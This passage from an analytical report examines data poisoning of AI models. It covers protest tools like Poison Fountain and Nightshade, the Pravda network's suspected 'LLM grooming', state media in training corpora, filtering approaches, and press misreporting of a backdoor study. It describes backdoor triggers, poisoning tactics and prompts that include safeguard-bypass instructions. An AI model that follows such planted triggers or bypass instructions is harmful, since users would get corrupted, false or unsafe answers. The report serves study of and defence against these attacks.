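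Overall damage to a model seems to depend on the share of bad data in its training corpus. Even 0.001% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's is 60 million tokens, or 60,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Common Crawl had stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain. The project could grow, since site owners can join just by changing their site's settings. A developer who trains on a small collection of scraped code would also be more exposed than one who trains on trillions of tokens.

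The constant variation makes the poison harder to trace. Deduplication can't remove documents that never repeat, and a developer who finds one false statement can't search for others like it. The researchers recommend that developers watch the forums where people announce these tools and avoid the addresses disclosed there. That would catch the three sources found in Common Crawl, but not a volunteer who installs Poison Fountain without announcing it.

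### Self-defence, protest and collateral harm

The argument for the image tools is based on harm to artists. Many found their pictures in LAION-5B, a public image dataset, though they had not agreed to this or been paid. Glaze's developers say that AI imitation takes commissions from artists and discourages students, and that courts and legislators may take years to respond. Thomson, a researcher in visual communication, describes data poisoning as an innovative solution to an intrusion on artists' moral rights.

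*New Nightshade Tool Makes Art into ‘Poison’ for Generative AI Image Engines* quotes a statement in which Nightshade's developers say their goal is "not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that paying artists becomes a realistic alternative. This argument holds even if protection is imperfect, as long as cleaning or discarding poisoned pictures costs AI developers something. It gets weaker as removal gets cheaper, and an AI developer who can run a detector like LightShed over a whole dataset may pay very little per picture.

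Poison Fountain, by contrast, aims to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Its website states this aim and calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species, according to Landymore (2026) in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. Its organisers think regulation is not enough because the technology is already everywhere. Their argument does not depend on whether AI companies get permission to use data or pay for it, so a company that licensed all its data would still be a target.

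The Stuff essay *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) places data poisoning in the traditions of civil disobedience, with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat as an example, and workplace sabotage. The comparison with Parks doesn't fit the artists' tools or the website owners' tools well. An artist who alters their own picture isn't disobeying anyone, and Parks protested publicly, whereas the Poison Fountain member who spoke to the press did so anonymously. Sabotage is a closer parallel. One of the essay's examples, hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls, also shows the main objection to sabotage, which is that it can harm people other than its target, in this case the guests.

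TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* raises the same concern about collateral damage. If Poison Fountain worked, it would first harm people who rely on a model's answers, such as a programmer who copies faulty code into a product, or the people who then use that product. They had no say in how the company collected its data. Glaze carries much less of this risk because it mainly affects people trying to copy a particular artist. Nightshade's risk is in between, because it can make a model draw a castle for anyone who asks for a dragon, but a bad picture rarely hurts anyone.

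Depending on how the owner sets up the tool, supporters can answer that a crawler collects poison only if it goes where it isn't wanted. Websites tell crawlers which pages to avoid in a file called robots.txt, and an owner can put a tarpit behind such a notice so that only crawlers that ignore the notice enter it. The developers' own sites don't work this way. Nepenthes leaves its maze open to crawlers by default, and Poison Fountain's server returns generated content even when a crawler requests robots.txt. A crawler that checks for permission therefore still collects the poison. The one archive known to have stored it, Common Crawl, also supplies researchers and small developers, who may be less able to clean their data than the large companies the protesters are targeting.

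In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that such methods count as resistance. He argues that tools like Glaze protect only artists who have heard of them and take the trouble to use them, and that AI companies can adapt. He also questions whether a tool designed with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in mind would affect newer systems such as GPT or Gemini. This is a fair criticism of the idea that the tools will change how the industry behaves, though an individual artist may not care if the tool stops one imitator.

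Hönig and colleagues worry more about the artists. Someone who trusts a weak tool may publish work that they would otherwise have kept offline, and end up worse off than with no tool. Hönig and colleagues wrote that users need to know how much protection they are getting and that artists need better alternatives. Glaze's developers overstated this position, taking the paper's message to be that imperfect protection is worse than none and that nobody should release it. They replied that virus scanners and spam filters are also imperfect but still useful.

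Glaze's developers state on their website that it is "not a permanent solution". They also say on the same page that adding noise to a picture doesn't break Glaze, but Hönig and colleagues found that noise alone significantly weakened version 1.1.1. An artist deciding whether to post a portfolio can't easily tell which statement applies to their own work, because the protection varies a lot between artists and the tool offers no way to check it.

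Website owners who only want to keep their work out of training data can also block crawlers, which doesn't add anything false to the data. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. Blocking works less well against crawlers that disguise themselves, and it can't remove pages from copies already made.

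## State propaganda and chatbots

Governments also publish text that can end up in training data, and they have more resources than protesters. The best-known suspected attempt to influence AI models this way is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Chatbots sometimes repeat claims that appear on these sites, but that alone doesn't show that the claims were in their training data.

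### Websites with hardly any readers

The network's sites publish only automatically translated copies of articles from Russian state media and posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, described the network in February 2024.

A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted 97 distinct sites. Its report *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) estimates that they publish more than 3.6 million articles a year. The figure is rough because the researchers scaled it up from what ten of the sites published in 48 hours. A Serbian-language site supplied more than half of that sample, which left out a site aimed at the United States that published more than all ten together. The researchers think the true number is higher.

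Hardly anyone reads these articles. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each, and half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight or fewer subscribers. The sites have no search function, and scrolling sometimes fails. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the intended audience is probably software, such as the crawlers that collect pages for search engines and training data. It named the suspected tactic "LLM grooming".

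The researchers also considered two other motives, which could apply at the same time. The operators may want to saturate the web so that other sites, such as Wikipedia, link to their articles, or to make claims more believable by repeating them in many places. The lack of readers is good evidence that the operators aren't trying hard to attract people, but weaker evidence that they are targeting training data, because a site built for search engines would look much the same.

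The researchers' argument from timing is also doubtful. Their report dates the network's creation to February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, but one of its footnotes gives early 2022. The dates may refer to different parts of the network.

### A third of answers or one in twenty

The network became widely known through NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. For example, it asked why Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform. Zelensky had not banned it, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Overall, the chatbots repeated a false claim in about a third of their answers, refuted it in 48% and gave no clear answer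 in 18%.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city to allow for random variation.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 45 (15 claims in three styles) | 13 |
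| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The two audits found roughly similar rates of chatbots linking to the network. Their results differ mainly on how often chatbots endorse what it publishes, and that rate depends heavily on which questions are asked and how the answers are scored.

NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The third style, which accounted for a third of the answers, was designed to make the chatbot fail and sometimes included instructions for getting around its safeguards. NewsGuard doesn't give separate results for the three styles, so the headline figure is consistent with a false-answer rate of anywhere from almost zero to about 50% for the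 other two. The Truth Social example shows that prompts without instructions for getting around safeguards also produced some false answers.

NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of mixing up answers that repeat a claim with answers that flag it as disinformation. The criticism is partly unfair because NewsGuard had a separate category for answers that refuted a claim. But NewsGuard published only a few of its prompts, so outsiders can't check how it scored the borderline cases.

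These differences may not explain the whole gap. Five of the 13 questions that Alyukov and colleagues asked came from NewsGuard's report, and they account for 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 false answers were to these five questions, the rate for them would be only 13%. The choice of chatbots may explain some of the rest. The timing may also matter, because Alyukov and colleagues ran their test in April 2025, about six weeks after NewsGuard published its examples. By then developers could have corrected those answers, and a web search would have turned up articles debunking the claims.

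The results from April 2025 also differed widely between products. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers. Copilot gave nearly all of the 34 answers that linked to the network, and almost a third of its answers contained such a link. Only four of the 34 used the link to support a false claim, but about ten presented the network's articles as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one included a warning that the site spreads disinformation.

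Both audits used chatbots from early 2025 that newer models have since replaced, so neither percentage describes current products.

### Data voids and grooming

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids. None of the 34 came from the three questions about well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked. Fourteen came from NewsGuard's questions and 20 from questions about obscure details found only in the network's stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited the network on a wide range of topics. A user would get a false answer only by asking a very specific question about a poorly covered subject, and only if the chatbot's safeguards also failed.

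The pattern is good evidence about when chatbots link to the network but weaker evidence against grooming, because an attempt to influence training would probably also work best on obscure topics. A network that republishes everything will also fill some data voids even if it isn't looking for them. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* acknowledges that a campaign could target these voids but argues that this is unlikely here, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it.

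A data void and grooming can both explain the same chatbot answer, since a publisher may be trying to influence chatbots on a topic that few reliable sources cover.

### What a chatbot's answer can't show

Most of the chatbots in these audits could search the web, and a link to an article in an answer shows only that the chatbot found the article when someone asked. The most common mistake in discussions of the audits is to infer that the chatbots learned the false claims in training.

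Training can't explain every case in which a chatbot repeats propaganda. One chatbot told NewsGuard that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, citing an article from 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its report on 6 March, and no developer could plausibly have trained a model on that article and released it in two weeks.

Answers without a link are harder to explain. At most 56 of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a false claim in NewsGuard's audit linked to the Pravda network. The rest could have come from training, from a search result that the chatbot didn't show, or from a false premise in the question that the chatbot repeated. The false claims may not have come from the network, because it republishes claims already available elsewhere.

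Switching off web search would help an auditor tell whether a chatbot learned a claim in training, especially if the auditor also compared claims from before and after the model's training cutoff. If a model without web search repeated an old claim but not a similar new one, training would be a likely explanation. The test still wouldn't show which website the claim came from.

Blocking a website does not change what a model has already learned. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) goes too far in stating that only a full retrain can fix a poisoned model, since further training corrected the direct answers in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment.

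### From "retrieved data" to "training data"

NewsGuard begins its report by accusing the network of infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which fits the evidence it collected. It later describes LLM grooming as "saturating AI training data", although it had not examined any training data. Readers could reasonably conclude that the network had affected either kind of data.

Many retellings kept only the claim about training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes the sentence about retrieved data, but its headline and opening paragraph say that the articles entered training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, an entry in a policy tracker, also presents this as fact. It adds that chatbots echoed at least 207 false claims from the network,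 but 207 is the number of claims NewsGuard had found on the network's sites, and NewsGuard tested the chatbots on only 15 of them. A security news site used the headline *Russia’s ‘Pravda’ Disinformation Network is Poisoning Western AI Models*.

The article count changed too. The American Sunlight Project had estimated a rate of 3.6 million articles a year from a sample taken in January and February 2025. NewsGuard reported this as 3.6 million articles published in 2024 that "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", although the chatbots it tested had cited only 92 articles. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* then credited the claim that the articles were reaching chatbots to the American Sunlight Project, which had not tested any chatbots.

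Some coverage also dropped the American Sunlight Project's caution about motives. The nonprofit's researchers had written that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models, but Re: Russia, an analysis site, presented this as the network's purpose. The nonprofit's own press release encouraged such readings by referring to "the likelihood that their content is flooding the training data". Seed Daily was more careful and reported the audit and the warning about training data as separate studies.

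### Looking for propaganda in training data

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl for the network and found 37 English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even 40,000 pages would be only 0.002% of a single crawl of 2 billion, and developers would filter them before training.

The researchers also tested whether a model had memorised propaganda. They gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue the text. The model's training data ends in December 2023, so they couldn't use this method for most of the Pravda network's articles and tested older material instead.

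| Material | What Common Crawl held | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| An article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about US laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site run by the covert Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media | Pages without the article text | No |
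| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release on Glassbridge sites | The full text | Yes, almost word for word |

Scripts load the text of the Glassbridge articles, so Common Crawl missed it, just as it missed the advertisements in Graf and colleagues' study. The result for Reliable Russian News shows that getting thousands of pages into Common Crawl doesn't guarantee that a model will memorise any of them.

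DFRLab's evidence doesn't establish its claims that propaganda has "already" compromised training data and that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future models. The memorised article came from RT, which publishes openly, and copies on other sites may have helped the model to learn it. A model that can complete an article from its first sentence also won't necessarily repeat the article's claims to someone who asks about Ukraine. DFRLab cites Souly and colleagues' 250 documents in support, but those planted a backdoor that triggers gibberish rather than a belief. DFRLab has shown that the Pravda network's text is available to developers, but not that any model has learned from it.

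### State media and what models say

There is much better evidence that ordinary state media affects models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined six studies, five of which concern China. The researchers had 530,694 scripted articles that the Chinese government had sent to newspapers to print, and they added 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

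The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open training corpus derived partly from Common Crawl, for documents that share long passages with these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese-language documents, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread to other sites before a crawler collected it.

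Next, they tested whether this text could change a model's answers. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had seen little Chinese, then gave it standard English post-training. After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. For example, the original model called China an autocracy, and a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy. Other Chinese news on the same topics and dates had a smaller effect, as did ordinary Chinese web pages.

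This experiment avoids the problem of retrieval, because the researchers trained the model themselves. It also shows that the slant can survive some post-training, whereas most of the preference for car makers in Graf and colleagues' larger models did not. But the added training used only the chosen articles, while in a real corpus they would be mixed with billions of other documents. We therefore can't infer from the figure of 6,400 how many articles a government would need to publish.

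For commercial models, Waight and colleagues had to rely on indirect evidence. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and had nine research assistants compare them without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose that answer about half the time. The researchers got similar results with several commercial models when they used questions from real users.

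They then compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to give more favourable answers about the government in the local language than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated parts of the work with the models available in 2026. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, and the newer models completed distinctive phrases from Chinese state media more often than the older ones had.

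A chatbot's answers may differ between languages for reasons other than state control of the media. People who write in Chinese may have different views about China from people who write in English, or may avoid criticising the government. Even the ordinary Chinese web pages in the training experiment made the model somewhat more favourable to the government. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. That seems reasonable, but the size of the effect on any commercial model is unknown.

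### How much of the web is state media

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* measured how much state media appears in FineWeb, the open corpus that Hu and colleagues used, and in its multilingual version. State media makes up 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, and a far higher share in some languages with little text online.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from government-controlled outlets |
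|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |

As the last column shows, these figures don't measure propaganda, because "state media" includes editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The controlled category covers outlets from many countries, including US-funded broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia, which the database behind the study reclassified as controlled in 2025. By this measure, controlled outlets supply about 10% of the Uyghur pages (0.178 × 0.585), but the total doesn't show which governments they belong to.

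*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* also reports that controlled outlets' share of the state media pages in English rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Their share of all English pages in the corpus rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, because state media as a whole fell from 0.36% of those pages to 0.19%. The sharp change in late 2024 happened mostly because independent broadcasters began to block crawlers. Blocking is a reasonable way for publishers to protect their work, but it means that a larger share of the remaining news comes from governments that want their news read as widely as possible.

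Repeated crawls amplify state media further. FineWeb's developers remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can appear many times. The study found 118 million state media articles in the corpora. Removing duplicates across all crawls would leave 58 million.

### When publishing counts as poisoning

Data poisoning is deliberate by definition, but intent is hard to establish from a website. One useful test is whether the publisher would publish the same material if nobody trained AI on the web. RT probably would, since it has an estimated 14.4 million visitors a month. China's scripted articles are also aimed at newspaper readers, and Waight and colleagues believe the articles' influence on models has so far been unintentional. They describe the mechanism as similar to data poisoning but not dependent on intent.

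The Pravda network is a harder case because it has so few readers. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who lives in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard treats this speech as a description of the network's strategy, but gives no evidence that Dougan runs the network. The operators may also have more ordinary motives. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and a large number of articles would help them do that. The public evidence suggests at most that the network may be a poisoning attempt, and it does not demonstrate any effect on a model's training.

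A government can also influence a corpus by censoring critical text, which makes favourable statements a larger share of what remains. This could affect a model in the same way as planting more favourable statements, but most people wouldn't call it data poisoning.

Not all state influence on chatbots is harmful. Waight and colleagues found signs of a similar effect with official vaccination schedules, where users usually want an answer that follows the local authorities. A developer who wants to reduce propaganda has to judge what the text says, because propaganda may reach the training corpus in the same way as useful public information.

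### Filtering propaganda

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers tried to remove Russian propaganda from the training data of TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. They first excluded websites on blocklists, including ones that European authorities such as Latvia's media regulator had banned, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in what was left. They then sorted the Russian-language documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian-language documents.

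Deleting whole topics removes propaganda on unlisted sites, but also ordinary history and accurate reporting by independent Russian journalists. A model trained on the rest will have less information about those subjects in Russian and may depend more on whatever a web search finds. The topic filter covered only Russian, but the Pravda network publishes in dozens of languages. The team's five benchmarks test grammar, comprehension and general knowledge, so they don't show whether the filtering changed the model's answers about the war.

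A basic weakness of blocklists is that they miss propaganda on sites they don't list. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured this in search results. They collected 2,183 pages in nine languages by searching for 20 common pro-Kremlin narratives, and had people judge whether each page supported the narrative. A combined list of known propaganda sites covered only 35% of the 388 pages judged to support one. Of the pages it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers.

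Much of what the list missed, however, isn't data poisoning, such as a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions on Russia hurt Europe. A developer might reasonably want to keep such opinions while excluding a network of sites that copy articles. Blocking the network's own addresses would do this fairly well until its operators registered new ones, but the same stories would remain on the sites they were copied from. Waight and colleagues found only 12% of matching documents on known government or news sites, which suggests that filtering out Chinese state media would run into the same problem.

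Language models can judge the text itself, and they did better than the blocklist. The best one that Tonneau and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4, found 69% of the supporting pages, and 73% of the pages it flagged were correct. It would do worse on a whole corpus, where supporting pages are much rarer than among search results for propaganda. If a filter finds a share r of them, wrongly flags a share f of the other pages, and the supporting pages make up a share π of the corpus, then

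share of flagged pages that are correct = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The results imply a false positive rate (f) of about 5.5%. If 1% of a corpus supported one of the narratives, only about 11% of the flagged pages would actually support it. That share might be higher in practice, because the pages that models wrongly flag mostly discuss the same subject without endorsing the narrative, and most web pages are about something else. People also find these judgements difficult. The annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

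Developers of chatbots that search the web can also change which sources the chatbots retrieve. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* gave four models state media articles to help them answer questions about 251 disputed territories. Articles from one country's outlets moved the answers towards that country's claims, especially when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. Drawing on the state media of every country involved made the answers more consistent across languages but not more accurate, at least when judged against Wikipedia. Alyukov and colleagues recommend both warning users when a search finds little reliable material and supporting news organisations that could fill the gap.

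## How the press has reported poisoning research

Coverage of the Pravda network often confused what a chatbot finds on the web with what it learned in training. News reports on laboratory experiments have had other problems. Most appear in coverage of Souly and colleagues' study, which used 250 documents to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish.

### What the researchers announced

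The study came out on 9 October 2025, and the institutions behind it published their own summaries. Anthropic's post applies the finding to models "of any size" in its title and includes the sentence "Model size does not matter for poisoning success" in its results section. The next sentence limits this claim to the sizes tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

Anthropic's post also covers more of the study's limits than the other announcements do. In its opening summary, Anthropic calls the backdoor narrow and "unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models". OODA Loop's *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors* reproduces this summary. In the last paragraphs, Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the trend holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that attackers still have to get their text into the training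 data and make the attack resist post-training.

The AI Security Institute chose a neutral title, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, and claimed success only for "every model we tested". But it did not mention in its post that the backdoor only made those models produce gibberish. It gave the theft of sensitive data as an example of what backdoors can do, though the study did not test that. It also pointed out that almost anyone can put poisoned text online, but not that the text must then get into a training corpus and its effect must survive post-training. The Institute's title was more accurate than Anthropic's, but Anthropic explained the study's limits more fully.

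The Oxford announcement by two members of Souly and colleagues' team uses almost the same sentences as Anthropic's summary, including the phrase "regardless of model size", but leaves out the sentence about gibberish that comes next in the summary.

### Eight news reports compared

The most careful report was The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, which discussed the risk under the subheading "Currently low risk". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reveals that as few as '250 malicious documents'* had a more alarming headline but quoted Anthropic's caveats at length and concluded that the attack is "easier than first thought, but still not easy". In Fortune's *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, Nolan (2025) interviewed one of the researchers and wrote that the test used a harmless example.

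Engadget's short report, *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors*, gives the model sizes but not the planted behaviour. The remaining four articles are TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?*, heise's *Data Poison in LLMs*, eWeek's *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier* (Harvey, 2025), and Futurism's *Researchers Find It's Shockingly Easy to Cause AI to Lose Its Mind* (Tangermann).

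The table shows what each outlet reported about the model sizes and the gibberish, and whether the outlet made clear that the study had not shown the other two steps.

| Report | Model sizes | Gibberish | Entry into a real corpus | Survival of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | 600 million to 13 billion | Yes, and calls the risk low | Described as a remaining obstacle | Described as a remaining obstacle |
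| PC Gamer | 600 million and 13 billion | Yes, with Anthropic's caveat | Described as a remaining obstacle | Described as a remaining obstacle |
| Nolan | No figures | Yes, and calls it harmless | Not mentioned | Quotes a researcher on clean training weakening backdoors |
| TechRadar | All four, plus two models from other tests | Yes, and calls it relatively harmless | Raised as a concern, but not as untested | Later training may help |
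| heise | 600 million to 13 billion | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Harvey | 600 million to 13 billion | Yes, but mixed with harmful requests | Not mentioned | Later training can weaken backdoors |
| Tangermann | "Four different sizes", no figures | Yes | Presented as something that will happen | Not mentioned |
| Engadget | 600 million to 13 billion | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

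These articles come mostly from technology sites and are not a representative sample, so they show which mistakes occur but not how common they are.

Seven of the eight articles mention the gibberish output, but only two mention that attackers still face the obstacle of getting poisoned documents into a training corpus. One possible reason is that Anthropic's post covers the gibberish in its opening summary and the obstacle near the end.

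Other outlets also kept important caveats. Expert Insights' *It’s Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* said the result might not hold for the largest models or for more harmful behaviour. Techzine described the effects as relatively harmless and noted that clean training can partly remove backdoors. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, a digest of an Ars Technica report, compared the 13 billion parameters tested with the hundreds of billions that commercial models often have.

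Press coverage can also be too reassuring. According to the Briefly digest, 50 to 100 "good" examples weaken a simple backdoor and 2,000 essentially eliminate it. But Souly and colleagues chose those examples to counteract a backdoor they already knew about, which a developer usually can't do.

*The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026), published more than a year later on 4 December, still used the figure of 250 without its context. Anand writes that "fewer than 300 poisoned files" can mislead a language model, but the article's opening gives neither the size of the models nor the planted behaviour. "Mislead" is also an odd word for a backdoor that makes a model produce random tokens, because nobody would believe them.

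### From 13 billion parameters to any size

The most common exaggeration is to apply the result to models of every size. Nolan wrote that the same few files had affected "the largest models on the market", but the largest model the study pretrained was far smaller than those. Later in the article, Nolan also reported that the gibberish attack is unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim.

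Anthropic's title made this mistake easy to make. The Decoder and PC Gamer also used the phrase "regardless of model size", but they gave the sizes soon afterwards, so an attentive reader could see which sizes the evidence covered.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Finds LLMs Can Be Poisoned Using Small Number of Documents* (2025) reported that, according to Anthropic, attacks "become easier as models scale up". This matches the research paper's conclusion, but Anthropic says in its post that it is unclear how far the trend will hold. Two accurate reports of the study could therefore give readers quite different ideas of how certain the finding is.

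### Possible harms and demonstrated ones

Harvey described models trained from scratch that respond to a trigger by "spewing gibberish or following harmful instructions". In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the models trained from scratch produced gibberish. The researchers planted the harmful instruction-following in separate experiments, by fine-tuning finished models on poisoned examples.

Harvey added that all the attacks succeeded "with similar poison counts". The Briefly digest gives 50 to 90 examples for a success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, against 250 documents for the gibberish backdoor. More importantly, similar counts would not mean similar effort, because a fine-tuning example and a web page in a pretraining corpus aren't interchangeable.

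Tangermann quoted a general statement from Anthropic's post that backdoors pose "significant risks to AI security", but left out Anthropic's judgement that this particular backdoor is unlikely to pose "significant risks" in frontier models. The article then describes the theft of user data through invisible commands on web pages as "a similar attack", although this is prompt injection rather than data poisoning.

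Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the researchers, told Nolan in an interview about two attacks that might follow. A model could drop its safety training when a prompt contains certain words, or it could become less helpful to people whose questions suggest that they belong to a particular group. The second would be hard to notice because the model would still answer. Nolan reported both as Mavroudis's worries, not as results, but the subheading above them states as fact that "Safety training can be quietly unwound".

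PC Gamer also mentioned data theft but correctly attributed it to other research that Anthropic cites, so readers could tell which harm the new study had tested.

### Laboratory models and commercial products

Some reports described experiments on the researchers' own models as if they were attacks on products. TechRadar wrote that simple attacks "can shatter even today’s most advanced LLMs" and that 250 files can make models "collapse instantly". The models that produced gibberish were never on sale, and they worked normally unless a prompt contained the trigger.

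TechRadar also listed "popular systems such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo" among the models that began to produce nonsense. Souly and colleagues used both, but in separate fine-tuning experiments, where they planted behaviour other than producing nonsense. They poisoned only their own fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, not the one other customers used. TechRadar included the researchers' warning that the study does not confirm more serious risks, but only in the second half of the article.

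Tangermann's full headline ends with "by Posting Poisoned Documents Online", but the researchers put the documents directly into their own training data rather than posting them. Anthropic called it "trivial" to create 250 documents, but getting them into a corpus is much harder.

heise kept the experiments apart, explaining that the researchers trained the gibberish models from scratch and fine-tuned Llama separately to follow harmful instructions. But the article ends by applying the result to the Pravda network. If 250 documents have a demonstrable effect, it argues, the potential damage from such campaigns "would be immense". But a number measured for a backdoor with a rare trigger doesn't carry over to political claims, which have to compete with other text.

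A year later, 凤凰网 covered Hu and colleagues' experiment, in which poisoned pretraining data made an agent issue an attacker's command. The outlet used the phrase "astonishing risk" in its headline, but ended the article by warning readers not to conclude that commercial agents commonly have such backdoors.

The same article describes the poison as "only" 0.1% of the data, a phrase Hu and colleagues also use in their abstract, but doesn't mention that this was about half a million documents. It also reports the 92.7% success rate for the ordinary trigger but not the 10.5% rate for the rare one. A small percentage can mislead readers who aren't told the size of the corpus, just as a small number of documents can mislead readers who aren't told what behaviour those documents planted.

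### A tool's aim and its effect

A simpler question about reports on Nightshade and Poison Fountain is whether they describe what each tool is meant to do or what it has done. The first reports on Poison Fountain appeared about a week after its launch, when nobody could have known its effect on a trained model.

Some outlets wrote headlines that described only an intent to interfere with AI data. Examples are Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, a digest of the report in The Register that other outlets followed, and SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Futurism's headline on the article by Landymore announced a tool that "Scrambles Brains of AI Systems". Landymore is much more cautious in the article itself, writing that the damage is possible "in theory" and that AI companies might be able to remove the data easily.

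Red Hot Cyber reported Poison Fountain's aim as fact, writing that the poisoned data "ends up in the training sets, degrading the accuracy and quality" of models. There is a little evidence for the first claim, since Common Crawl had stored a few documents from Poison Fountain, but nobody has shown that a model became worse as a result.

Red Hot Cyber describes Poison Fountain as largely based on Anthropic's research of the previous October, and SC Media mentions research on data poisoning as the project's inspiration. Anthropic had acknowledged that publishing its results might encourage people to try such attacks. But the study supports Poison Fountain less than its organisers believe, because the project serves many unrelated errors instead of the single repeated pattern that the study tested.

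By August 2026, headlines differed widely on whether the protest was working. TechRadar wrote that the movement "wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini", which fairly describes its aim. It then argued that "It's not just theory" because data poisoning is a real field of research. That research shows that poisoning can work under some conditions, but not that these activists have met them.

Two weeks later, AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that a group had got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The error came from false pages that the search retrieved, not from a change to a trained model. "Lobotomising" suggests permanent brain damage, whereas this error could disappear once the search stopped returning those pages.

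Coverage of Nightshade has a similar mixture. Futurism, which published Landymore's article, had earlier used the headline "Software Released to Make Your Original Art Poison AI Models That Scrape It". The headline describes the tool's purpose, but a quick reader might take it as a guarantee. Built In's *What Is Data Poisoning?* credits the tool with letting artists "prevent their art from being used to train generative AI". Nightshade is only meant to make training on a picture costly, and can't stop anyone from doing it.

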